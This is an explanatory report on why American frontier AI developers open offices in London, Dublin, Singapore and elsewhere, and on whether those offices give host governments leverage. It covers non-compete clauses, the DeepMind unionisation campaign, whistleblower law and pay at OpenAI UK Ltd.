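# Overseas offices of frontier AI developers: recruiting research talent and the effect on regulation

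## What an overseas office is, and how it could give a government influence

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the leading ones are American: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, and Microsoft (through Microsoft AI). All five employ people outside the United States. OpenAI opened its first foreign office in London in June 2023. Anthropic reported offices in 12 cities in *New offices in Paris and Munich expand European presence* (November 2025). Eight were abroad, including Paris and Munich.

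This spread raises three questions. The first is why companies open these offices when the industry is centred in California. The second is how competition for staff determines where people do safety research, which means work on making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for dangerous abilities and keeping them under human oversight. The third is whether an office gives the local government more power over the company than it would otherwise have.

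Companies and their hosts nearly always give talent as the reason for opening an overseas office. OpenAI (2023) presented its London office as a chance "to attract world-class talent". NDTV reported that Mike Wiseman of British Land had told CNBC that talent was the main reason firms were moving to London. British Land lets offices, so Wiseman had an interest in saying this. Companies and hosts also cite talent when an office has other work to do. When OpenAI opened in Paris in November 2024, it said the team would work with French businesses, institutions and developers, and the same announcement quoted a French minister who credited "the quality of our talent and researchers" (OpenAI, 2024). Praise for local talent is therefore weak evidence of why an office opened, and the jobs the company fills there are better evidence.

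### Four things called an office

In everyday use, "overseas office" can mean a research team, a sales team, a legal establishment or a headquarters. One address can hold all four, but often does not.

OpenAI's London site is only partly a research office, meaning one whose staff build or study models. In February 2026 the company said London would become its largest research hub outside the United States. It had around 30 researchers there at the time, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Two months later, ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push* put the total London staff at around 200, including engineers and people in customer support, marketing and sales.

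Anthropic's Singapore office, which opened on 14 October 2026, is a sales office. Chris Ciauri, who runs the company's international business, described its usual presence in a new market as sales, technical help before and after a sale, customer success, partner management and public policy. He said that Anthropic had no plans "to necessarily bring research here", though that could change as its research teams assessed local talent. The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* found at least 12 Singapore jobs on the company's careers page. One was for a "research economist", but a job title is weak evidence of what work an office does, and so is the word "lab". The Business Times' *Anthropic将于10月在新加坡开设办事处* reported that OpenAI announced an "applied AI" laboratory in Singapore in May 2026, which is to have more than 200 specialists and is part of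 a plan worth S$300 million. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to open Singapore office in October* described two quite different purposes for the OpenAI and Google DeepMind laboratories there, helping local industry adopt AI and speeding up frontier development.

Establishment is the legal term for a stable presence in a country, and it can determine which regulator oversees a company. It does not have to be where the company's staff work. OpenAI Ireland Ltd joined Ireland's public register of lobbyists in November 2024, and its entry (Lobbying.ie, *OpenAI Ireland Ltd*, 2024) lists a Dublin address and a contact telephone number with France's dialling code.

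A headquarters is the place from which executives run a company or a region of it. The parent companies of all five developers are headquartered in the United States, but there are also regional headquarters, and a site can become one without much notice. OpenAI's Dublin office started in September 2023 with nine open jobs. Reuters reported in *OpenAI launches office in Dublin with nine job listings* (2023) that Jason Kwon, then the company's chief strategy officer, said the office would not be the European headquarters and no executive would run it, at least not yet. By February 2026, Tech.eu was describing Dublin as OpenAI's European headquarters. Anthropic also has its regional headquarters in Dublin and has offices in London and Zurich, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* (2025).

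OpenAI therefore runs its European business from inside the European Union and does much of its European research in London, outside it. The company seems to be drawn to the two places for different reasons. In a statement OpenAI published when it announced the Dublin office, the head of IDA Ireland, the state agency that works to attract foreign investors, called the country a hub for "administrative, regulatory, and innovation activities". In 2023, The Decoder's *OpenAI opens first international office in London* noted that being in London brought the company closer to policymakers, "but not too close", since Britain had left the EU.

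The table covers the main offices, with the position as of early December 2026. "By" marks the date at which an office already existed.

| Developer | City | Opened or announced | Main function |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | London | June 2023 | Research, engineering, sales |
| OpenAI | Dublin | September 2023 | Operations, trust and safety, sales, security engineering, legal; later European headquarters |
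| OpenAI | Singapore | Announced October 2024 | Regional office; applied AI laboratory announced May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Paris | November 2024 | Business partnerships |
| OpenAI | Zurich | Announced December 2024 | Research |
| OpenAI | Munich | May 2025 | Support for customers and partners |
| Anthropic | London | By 2025 | Research, engineering, sales |
| Anthropic | Dublin | By 2025 | Regional headquarters |
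| Anthropic | Zurich | By November 2025 | Research and engineering |
| Anthropic | Tokyo, Seoul, Bengaluru | By November 2025 | Mainly sales and customer support |
| Anthropic | Paris, Munich | Announced November 2025 | Commercial, policy and partnership work |
| Anthropic | Singapore | October 2026 | Sales, support and policy |
| Google DeepMind | London | 2010, as an independent start-up; Google bought it in 2014 | Research |
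| Google DeepMind | Singapore | By September 2026 | Laboratory for research and local adoption |
| Meta | Paris | 2015 | Research |
| Microsoft AI | London | Announced April 2024 | Model development |

The table leaves out smaller sites. OpenAI announced a Brussels office along with those in Paris and Singapore (TNW, 2024), and Anthropic had a Sydney office by September 2026. The listed sites also differ greatly in size. Google DeepMind employed around 2,000 people in Britain in early 2026, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*.

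### Power over a company with and without an office

A developer's home state is the country where it has its headquarters and parent company, which is the United States for every developer in the table. A host state is a country where the developer has an office but not its headquarters. Google DeepMind began in London, but Britain is a host state for it because its parent company is American.

A government can have power over a company that has neither its headquarters nor an office in the country. Market reach is the legal power a country has because the company sells to people there or affects them. In March 2023, when OpenAI had no office outside the United States, Italy's data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month.

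Leverage is a wider notion than legal power. It is a government's ability to change what a company does by imposing a cost, or withholding a benefit, that the company cannot cheaply avoid. Italy had leverage in 2023 because the way to avoid the order was to give up Italian users. The question about offices is whether they add anything to that, and there are five routes by which they might:

- Courts can reach people and property on their own territory. OpenAI's managing director for Britain, Ireland and northern Europe works from London, as ITPro's *The UK has the talent, ambition, and entrepreneurial energy* reported in November 2026, so a British judge could summon her. The company has also leased 88,500 square feet in King's Cross, according to its law firm, Osborne Clarke (2026).
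- Employment law generally follows the place of work. An English court would normally decide whether a non-compete clause, a contract term that stops a departing employee from working for a rival for a set period, binds a researcher in London.
- Some regulators' jurisdiction follows establishment. Under the EU's data-protection law a company with its main establishment in Dublin deals chiefly with the Irish regulator.
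- Officials and local staff meet. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a partnership with the British government, a programme of technical information sharing with the AI Security Institute (AISI, the government body that tests frontier models) and an intention to enlarge its British presence, all together.
- A company that plans to expand wants things from the government, such as visas, planning consent and public contracts, and a government can hold them back. The expansion of OpenAI's London research came while governments were "vying for investment" from model developers, in the words of Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026).

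The routes through courts, employment law and establishment have legal force, so they would work even if a company disliked the result. Contact and investment depend on goodwill, though ministers and companies talk about them most. In both Paris and Munich, OpenAI said that a local presence would strengthen its collaboration with the government. Singapore gives some reason for caution about that claim. When Anthropic launched its office there, it signed an agreement with the government that covered safety testing, among other things. But it had worked with Singaporean institutions on AI safety since 2023, three years before the office opened, and its regional policy head said the agreement gave Singapore no priority access to models before their commercial release.

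A company can also expand one kind of investment in a country while holding back another. OpenAI announced its permanent London office, due to open in 2027 with room for more than 500 staff, weeks after saying it would pause Stargate UK, its British data-centre project. A government that counts both as "AI investment" may find that it can influence one but not the other.

### The threat to leave

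An overseas office can also give the company influence over the government. The company may threaten to move jobs elsewhere, and a government that wants those jobs may soften its rules even without a threat.

Anthropic gave the clearest relocation warning in the companies' American policy submissions. Responding to a February 2025 White House request for advice on a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote in March that developers "may be forced to relocate operations overseas" or postpone research. The company repeated the point that July in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) treats the March warning as part of a wider campaign against regulation. Abiri presents it alongside Anthropic's request that the government "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" and introduces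 both as pleas for regulatory relief.

The submission does not support that reading. The barriers in question were those that slow federal agencies in buying and using AI. The relocation warning was about electricity. Anthropic expected a single frontier training run to need about five gigawatts by 2027 and asked for 50 gigawatts of new capacity for the industry. It also asked for faster permits for power lines and data centres, so it did want some rules eased, but not rules about AI safety. In the same document it asked the government to preserve the American AI Safety Institute, and in July it called for mandatory transparency about safety testing. The warning was that model training and the storage of model weights (the files that hold a trained model) might move to countries with cheap energy, and it did not concern researchers in London or Zurich. It was also addressed to the government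 of the developer's home country, which has the most to lose if the developer leaves.

Abiri has stronger evidence for the general pattern. He quotes OpenAI telling the same consultation that state-level AI laws could weaken American competitiveness and national security, and Google asking for federal rules that would override them. Both argue in those passages that the United States will lose a race with China. Companies can persuade legislators with that argument without moving any jobs. He also cites a May 2023 Reuters report whose headline gave the OpenAI chief executive's warning that the company might leave the EU if regulations there "bite". OpenAI had no EU office then, so leaving would have meant withdrawing its product. It announced the Dublin office four months later.

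Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets, which would make a government's fear of such threats mostly misplaced. But much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, as he acknowledges in a note, and findings about car factories may not apply to a few dozen researchers. The main obstacle to moving those researchers is their unwillingness to go, since the computers that train the models are usually somewhere else already. If a lab opened an office because the people it wanted would not go to California, closing it would mean losing some of them to a local rival. The lab therefore has a reason to keep the office, which a government needs if it is to have leverage. The same loss makes the government's own threat awkward, because a minister who drives the office out loses those people too.

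### Testing whether the office mattered

For any dispute or bargain between a government and a developer, the useful test is whether the outcome would have been the same without the office. Three kinds of evidence help answer this. The first is whether the legal power the government used depends on a local presence. Italy's 2023 order plainly did not. The second is whether the cooperation began before the office opened, as Anthropic's safety work in Singapore did. The third is whether a similar country without an office obtained the same thing.

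Such comparisons rarely isolate the effect of an office, because companies put offices where they already have customers. When OpenAI (2025) announced its Munich office, Germany had more ChatGPT users than any other European country and was among OpenAI's three largest markets for paying subscribers. If a German government later wins a concession from OpenAI, those subscribers are likely to be the main reason, and the office's presence would not show that it had contributed. The office deserves credit only if the government used something the market alone could not have given it, such as a local manager whom a court could summon or a regulator with authority over the company because it had settled there.

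## Google DeepMind: a London laboratory with an American owner

British ministers played no formal part in any of the decisions that settled who controls Google DeepMind, although Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and its British workforce is about ten times the size of OpenAI's. If a large research base gives a government influence over a developer, that influence should be easiest to see at Google DeepMind.

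### How control moved to California

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $600 million (Analytics India Magazine, *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid*). As part of the sale, Google agreed to the founders' request for an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. The government had no part in this arrangement. Neither company published the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not judge whether it did anything. The promise was also weak because the people best placed to insist on it now worked for Google.

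*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that the founders later spent about two years negotiating with Google for more independence, and that their proposals included a partial spin-out. They also proposed the kind of legal structure that non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. According to the Wall Street Journal account quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The founders could have refused to sell in 2014, but by 2021 Google owned the company and paid for its computers, so about all they could still threaten was to resign.

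In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis ran the combined unit from London until August 2026, when he gave up the role of chief executive to become chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, would run the unit and report to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters.

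*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three anonymous DeepMind engineers who said that power was shifting from London to Mountain View. Google disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the unit would keep its research autonomy. The engineers spoke when morale was low, and Google had good reason to reassure its London staff. Nobody disputes, though, that the unit no longer has its own chief executive and that its day-to-day head is now based in California.

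### What Britain could have required

Britain had few legal powers to intervene in Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. The Enterprise Act 2002 let ministers intervene in mergers on a few public-interest grounds, including national security. In most cases they could do so only if the target had British turnover above £70 million or the merger gave the companies at least a quarter of some market. DeepMind had almost no revenue, so the purchase would have been hard to bring within either test.

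Ministers could still have asked Google for promises. When the Japanese company SoftBank bought the chip designer Arm in 2016, it gave binding undertakings to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and double its British staff within five years. It did so under the Takeover Code, which mainly covers companies with publicly traded shares. DeepMind was private, so a similar promise would have needed a separate contract. It might not have achieved much, because Google kept DeepMind in London and enlarged it without any such obligation. Britain had no say over how Google used the technology, and promises about jobs and location would not have changed that.

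The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, would give ministers much more power over the sale if it happened today. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company that works in one of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. A deal that needs approval is void if it goes ahead without it. The original definition of AI was fairly narrow, covering systems for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, and for cyber security. A start-up that trained programs to play video games, as DeepMind did in 2014, might have fallen outside it, but ministers can also call in deals that did not require notification. If they find a risk to national security, they can block a purchase, unwind it or attach conditions. They have used conditions to restrict who sees sensitive information and to keep particular capabilities in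 Britain.

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a minister could now require a buyer to keep core research in London or give notice before moving technology abroad. But the Act applies only when somebody acquires control of a company or an asset, and it does not cover deals completed before 12 November 2020, such as Google's purchase of DeepMind. Replacing a London chief executive with a Californian manager would not count as an acquisition, and rivals can hire a laboratory's staff one by one without triggering the Act. Ministers can intervene only on national security grounds, which would be awkward to invoke against an owner from Britain's closest ally. They would also have to know at the time of sale what they would want ten years later, and in 2014 hardly anyone in government could have known that.

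### The people rivals came for

Google DeepMind's British workforce of about 2,000 seems to be roughly half of its staff. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reports that the nearly 200 employees who signed a letter in May 2024 made up about 5% of staff, which implies a total of around 4,000 at that time.

For most of the 2010s, few organisations employed people who had trained very large models. DeepMind recruited such people to London from many countries, and they settled there. A competitor that opens an office in the city can hire them without their having to move house, change their children's schools or apply for an American visa. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged to City AM that OpenAI had hired from DeepMind, and said its pay would be "very competitive" with DeepMind's. Suleyman, the co-founder, now runs Microsoft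 AI, which has its own London laboratory. In 2026 three London-based researchers known for AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic. One was John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for that work.

Employees told Nolan that the departures were due to aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind, and the hope of getting shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Google responded with large retention bonuses for some staff. This competition benefits Britain by keeping expertise in London, but the researchers mostly move from one American-owned lab to another.

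### Non-compete clauses and paid leave

DeepMind has also used contracts to slow these moves. Former employees described its non-compete clauses to Business Insider, whose findings appear in TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*. Researchers on important projects such as Gemini, Google's main family of models, often cannot join a competitor for six months, and senior researchers may have to wait a year. Some spend this time on garden leave, on full pay without working. Google called its terms standard in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). The "despair" in the headline came from Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, so the rule he was complaining about hindered his new employer's hiring.

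English courts treat such a clause as void unless it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. A judge might well accept six months for someone who knows how an unreleased model works, but a year would be harder to defend. California has refused to enforce these clauses since 1872, and since January 2024 its statute has also covered contracts signed elsewhere. A researcher who leaves DeepMind therefore has a better chance of starting at once with a rival in San Francisco than with one in King's Cross. That gives some support to the critics cited by TechRepublic, who said the clauses could push researchers abroad.

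The British government has twice considered restricting non-compete clauses. In May 2023 it proposed limiting them to three months, but never introduced the legislation. In November 2025 a new government published a working paper with options ranging from a limit to an outright ban. No reform appears to have become law by early December 2026. The effect of any reform would depend heavily on whether it also covered garden leave. The 2023 plan did not, so an employer could have responded to the three-month limit by writing longer notice periods into its contracts and paying people to stay at home.

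Parliament could change how fast knowledge passes between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic by amending one rule of employment law. It has this power only because the researchers work in Britain, and none of the companies could avoid the change while keeping its London staff. At present the law mostly helps the employer.

### The campaign for a union

Staff have also tried to use employment law to influence whom Google sells to. The letter of May 2024 asked Google to end its contracts with military organisations and create a new governance body. It referred to Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In February 2025 Google removed from its published AI principles a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. By April about 300 London employees had begun to organise, as the Financial Times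 reported and ZDNet Korea's *구글, AI 윤리 약속 철회…딥마인드 직원들, 노조 결성 나섰다* relayed, and at least five had resigned.

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter opposing the deal. The contract states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it also states that Google cannot veto lawful government decisions about its use, according to Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. The article is about Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned over the deal. He had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and he said that Google's policy staff did not attend to it until after the company had signed.

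In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition jointly with another union, Unite. Recognition means that an employer agrees to negotiate with a union on behalf of a defined group of staff. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) described this as a vote by the British staff, but only union members took part. Google correctly told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage. Union members nearly always want their union recognised, and the CWU did not announce how many people voted.

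The organisers wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries using its AI and to restore the deleted promise, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. In CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the union also asked for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics body. Employees were asking for roughly what the founders thought they had obtained as a condition of the sale twelve years earlier. Computer Weekly also reported talk of "research strikes", in which staff would hold back work that improves Google's models.

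Google refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, the state conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), the two sides then have 20 working days to negotiate, which they can extend by agreement. If the talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can impose recognition. The Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an earlier application from the same unions concerning Google UK Limited.

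By August the parties were still arguing over which employees the union would represent. On 1 December Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported that about 1,200 London staff would soon vote, with a simple majority of votes deciding the outcome. The organisers hoped that more than half of eligible staff would vote. There was no result by early December. Steinhorn's newsletter belongs to The Worker Agency, a communications firm that works on labour campaigns, and she interviewed supporters of the union, so her description of management as "timid" calls for some caution.

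Even a clear win might not give the organisers what they want. Steinhorn reported Google's position that a recognised union may bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company accepts. The law largely supports Google. When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, the employer has to negotiate only on pay, hours and holidays, and the unions' *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked for recognition on those subjects. Google could choose to discuss more.

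A strike over military contracts would face a related difficulty, because British law protects strikers only in disputes about matters such as terms and conditions of work. In 1977 the Court of Appeal held that a threat by BBC technicians to stop the broadcast of a football final to apartheid South Africa was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the answer might have differed if the union had first demanded a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. On that reasoning, the demand for a right of moral refusal has a stronger legal basis than the demand that Google end its military work altogether, because it concerns the terms of employment. A right of refusal would also achieve less, since Google could give the work to someone in California.

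### Speaking out

Some employees have gone to the press instead. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Sofia Liguori, a London research engineer, resigned in October 2026 and spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her contract. She said that colleagues feared retaliation, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google responded that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and policies that forbid retaliation. tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu* reports that a DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin is pursuing an employment claim, saying that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its work for Israel, and that Google disputes his account.

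Liguori also made public a clause that bars DeepMind researchers for life from sharing negative opinions of the company. She told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier lab with a term this strict. In November, *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (Spider's Web, 2026) reported that some staff were rebelling against provisions that could silence them after they left. By December the company was considering amending existing contracts.

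British law already overrides such clauses in some cases. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reveal information if they reasonably believe that it shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, or a few other kinds of wrongdoing, and that revealing it is in the public interest. A contract term cannot prevent a protected disclosure, and dismissing a worker for making one is automatically unfair. The danger need not be in Britain, so a researcher with evidence that a model was likely to cause unlawful deaths abroad could rely on the Act.

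The protection has gaps that matter at an AI lab. It covers disclosures of information, so a worker who says only that a lawful contract is shameful is probably not protected. Protection is strongest for workers who tell their employer or an official body on a government list, and those who go to a newspaper must meet stricter conditions. Britain has no single AI regulator to put on the list. A safety researcher who believes a model is dangerous, but cannot point to a broken law or an identifiable threat to people, has little assurance of being protected if they speak publicly.

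### Whether a large research base gives the state control

British employment law changed Google's behaviour at least once in 2026. In October unions gained a legal right of access to workplaces, and within days Google agreed to let Prospect, a union separate from the two seeking recognition, speak to its British staff. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, noted that the agreement covers the King's Cross site, and Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* also linked it to the new rules. Google might have allowed this anyway, but the timing suggests otherwise. The office mattered because the right of access applies only to workplaces in Britain. But every employer in Britain has the same duty, and the change benefited a union without giving ministers any say over a model.

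Britain did not shape the decisions that matter most for AI policy: the terms of the 2014 sale, the failed autonomy plan, the 2023 merger, the Pentagon contract and the reorganisation of August 2026. This is weaker evidence that Britain lacks influence than it looks, since there is no public sign that ministers tried. They might have gained something by pressing Google in private over its military contracts. But Britain is a military ally of the United States and has been courting the same companies for investment, which gave ministers reasons not to press. Semafor suggested that the union alone could lead Google to slow its British spending, and a minister would expect a public quarrel to have the same effect.

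The researchers have the most immediate leverage because they are hard to replace. DeepMind has avoided layoffs for years, according to Steinhorn, and it began to reconsider its lifelong gag clause after one engineer made the clause public. But hundreds of signatures did not undo the Pentagon deal. A government could strengthen the researchers' position without Google's consent by widening what unions may bargain over, limiting non-compete clauses, or extending whistleblower protection to warnings about dangerous models. Google could respond by moving more work to Mountain View, and staff already describe a "background pressure" in that direction, but it would lose some London researchers to rivals.

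## OpenAI and Anthropic in London, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both opened their first London offices in 2023. In mid-April 2026, when each had about 200 people in the city, they announced leases three days apart on much larger buildings near Google DeepMind's. One reason was to recruit from DeepMind. Both companies also wanted to serve customers and meet ministers, and Anthropic had just fallen out with the American military.

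### Researchers, staff and seats

OpenAI announced its London office on 28 June 2023 and planned to hire for research, engineering, and sales and related jobs. By July 2025 the team had more than 100 people, according to OpenAI's announcement of its partnership with the British government. Anthropic also opened its first London office in 2023, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Plots Major London Expansion* (2026).

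Reports of the 2026 expansions mix the number of researchers already in London, the company's total staff there, and the number of people a new building could hold.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in London | About 30 (February 2026) | About 60 (April 2026) |
| All staff in London | About 200 (April 2026) | Just over 200 (April 2026) |
| Capacity of the new office | 544 | About 800 |
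| Size of the new office | 88,500 sq ft | 158,000 sq ft |
| Address | Regent Quarter, King's Cross | One Triton Square, near Euston |

The OpenAI figures appear together in Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office* (2026). The details of Anthropic's lease come from CoStar News' *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic for 158,000-square-foot London HQ* (2026), which put OpenAI's new office at 77,000 square feet. OpenAI's lawyers gave the larger figure. The weakest number in the table is the count of 60 Anthropic researchers, which Claw Times, a small website, took from the Times of India. The count covers researchers of every kind, and some of them probably do no safety research, since Anthropic has advertised London jobs on the training runs that produce its models.

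Several outlets compared OpenAI's 30 researchers with Google DeepMind's 2,000 employees in Britain, which makes the gap look far wider than it is. The 2,000 figure covers all staff, so the fair comparison is with OpenAI's 200 employees in Britain.

The number of seats in each office is the least reliable guide to what either company will do. If researchers kept their April share of the workforce, a full OpenAI office would hold about 80 of them and a full Anthropic office about 240, but a lease does not oblige a company to hire anyone. Meta previously leased Anthropic's building, One Triton Square, but never moved in, and in 2023 it paid British Land £149 million to give up the lease. Anthropic's figure of 800 people may also be conservative. CoStar News pointed out that 158,000 square feet is much more than 800 people need, and at OpenAI's density the space would fit about 970.

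### What OpenAI's London researchers are responsible for

In February 2026 OpenAI promised to make London its largest research hub abroad, but declined to say how many people it would hire or how much it would spend. By April a spokesperson was saying that London was already "home to our largest international research hub", in Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*. About 30 people seem to have been enough to make London the largest, so the February promise committed the company to very little that anyone could check.

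Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that London staff would "own key components" of the company's frontier research, including work on safe model development. His remarks first appeared in The Times, according to Built In's *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London*. In a statement quoted by Tech.eu, OpenAI listed the areas of work as data, evaluation, alignment and reliability. Data researchers choose and prepare the material that a model learns from, and evaluation researchers measure what it can do. Alignment is the attempt to make a model act as its developers intend, and reliability is whether it does so consistently. Work in all four areas improves the product and can also make it safer.

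To "own" a component here means to be responsible for it rather than assist a team in San Francisco. There is some sign that this is already happening. Phoebe Thacker, who leads the London site, is also global head of OpenAI's data research programmes, and London researchers had worked on GPT-5.2 and the coding assistant Codex before the February announcement.

OpenAI's British subsidiary, OpenAI UK Ltd, carries out research and other services for its American parent, which covers its costs and adds a profit margin, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), which cites the subsidiary's 2025 accounts. Under contracts of this kind, the parent normally owns whatever the subsidiary produces. A British minister or judge with power over OpenAI UK Ltd would therefore have power over it as an employer and tenant, but probably not over OpenAI's models.

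The same arrangement gave the subsidiary a profit of £31.7 million in 2025, although OpenAI as a whole lost billions of dollars that year. Britain charged £11.4 million in tax on that profit and also collects income tax on some very large salaries. This revenue gives ministers a further reason to be careful with the company.

### Pay in London

OpenAI UK Ltd's accounts are the best public evidence of what a frontier lab pays in London. The subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025, up from 55 in 2024, and spent about £258 million on them, or £2.3 million each. That included £87.4 million in wages, around £795,000 each, and £167.8 million in OpenAI shares. The average per employee in 2024 was £1.1 million, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, which summarises a Guardian report.

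Most employees probably received much less than the average. Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) noted that the biggest packages go to the researchers who build the most advanced models, while the London workforce also includes people in sales, marketing and government affairs. The share figure is also an accounting charge that depends on the value of OpenAI's shares. That value rose steeply during 2025, which may explain part of the apparent doubling in pay. The shares still have real value to staff, as City AM reported that OpenAI has already let employees sell some of theirs, although the company is not listed.

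No equivalent figure exists for Google, but City AM reported, citing the pay-data website Levels.fyi, that senior AI engineers at Google in Britain were moving towards packages well over £1 million. Chen had promised pay "very competitive" with DeepMind's, and OpenAI's £2.3 million average and the Google figure suggest that OpenAI's best-paid London researchers earn at least as much as their counterparts at Google. The figures don't prove this, because a handful of enormous packages could account for OpenAI's average. Google's shares are also easier to sell, since its parent company is listed, while OpenAI's staff can sell only when the company arranges it. However, OpenAI's shares might jump in value if the company listed, a gain Google researchers can't hope for.

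Much less is known about Anthropic. In October 2026 it was offering £145,000 for a personal assistant in London (Koopman 2026, *Anthropic offers £145k for London personal assistant amid AI agent boom*). That is more than three times the median full-time wage in Britain. The salary doesn't show what researchers earn, but it suggests that Anthropic pays London staff well above local rates even for ordinary jobs.

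These sums make it unlikely that either company came to London for cheap labour. City AM quoted Chen as saying that "AI talent is very valuable and we need to be competitive everywhere". The competition also puts pressure on British employers. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, described American labs taking record amounts of office space while the boom squeezed local start-ups. The public bodies and charities that employ safety researchers have to recruit in the same market.

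### Customers and contacts in government

About 170 of OpenAI's 200 London staff and 140 of Anthropic's are not researchers, although some of them are engineers who work closely with the research teams. This suggests that recruiting research talent is not the only reason for these offices.

Much of the rest is sales work. Anthropic says its London office runs sales for Britain, Ireland, the Benelux countries, the Nordic countries and Israel. Pip White, who heads that region, began her explanation of the new lease by saying that "Europe's largest businesses and fastest-growing startups are choosing Claude" and that Anthropic was "scaling to match". City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* reported that British bank bosses were also contacting the company because they were worried about its latest models. Britain is among the top ten countries for use of ChatGPT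 and OpenAI's programming interface, according to ITPro.

The government is also a customer. UKTN's *OpenAI secures first permanent London office* (2026) noted that OpenAI had signed contracts with the Ministry of Justice and begun storing British customers' data in Britain since its 2025 agreement with ministers. Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) reported that Anthropic had made its own agreement earlier, in February 2025, to help transform public services.

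Both companies have also hired people who used to run the government or advise it. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025, and George Osborne, a former chancellor, went to OpenAI. In September 2026 Anthropic appointed Matt Clifford as managing director of international affairs, working from London. According to Free Times' *Anthropic Names Matt Clifford Managing Director of International Affairs* (2026), he had led preparations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, helped to shape the taskforce that became AISI and written the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which set out the government's strategy in 2025. He still chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research in AI and other fields.

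Hires like these are a benefit of having an office in London, where most former ministers and advisers live. They help the company understand and persuade the government, but they seem less likely to help the government influence the company, unless Clifford can change Anthropic's decisions from the inside.

### The Pentagon dispute and Britain's approach to Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the American government began when the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or in autonomous weapon systems. In early 2026 the Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to National Technology News' *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute*. The label marks a supplier as a danger to military systems and can cause it to lose business with both the Pentagon and defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation, a court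 blocked it, and the Pentagon appealed. In the spring AI News reported that the case was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In September Free Times described the dispute as ongoing.

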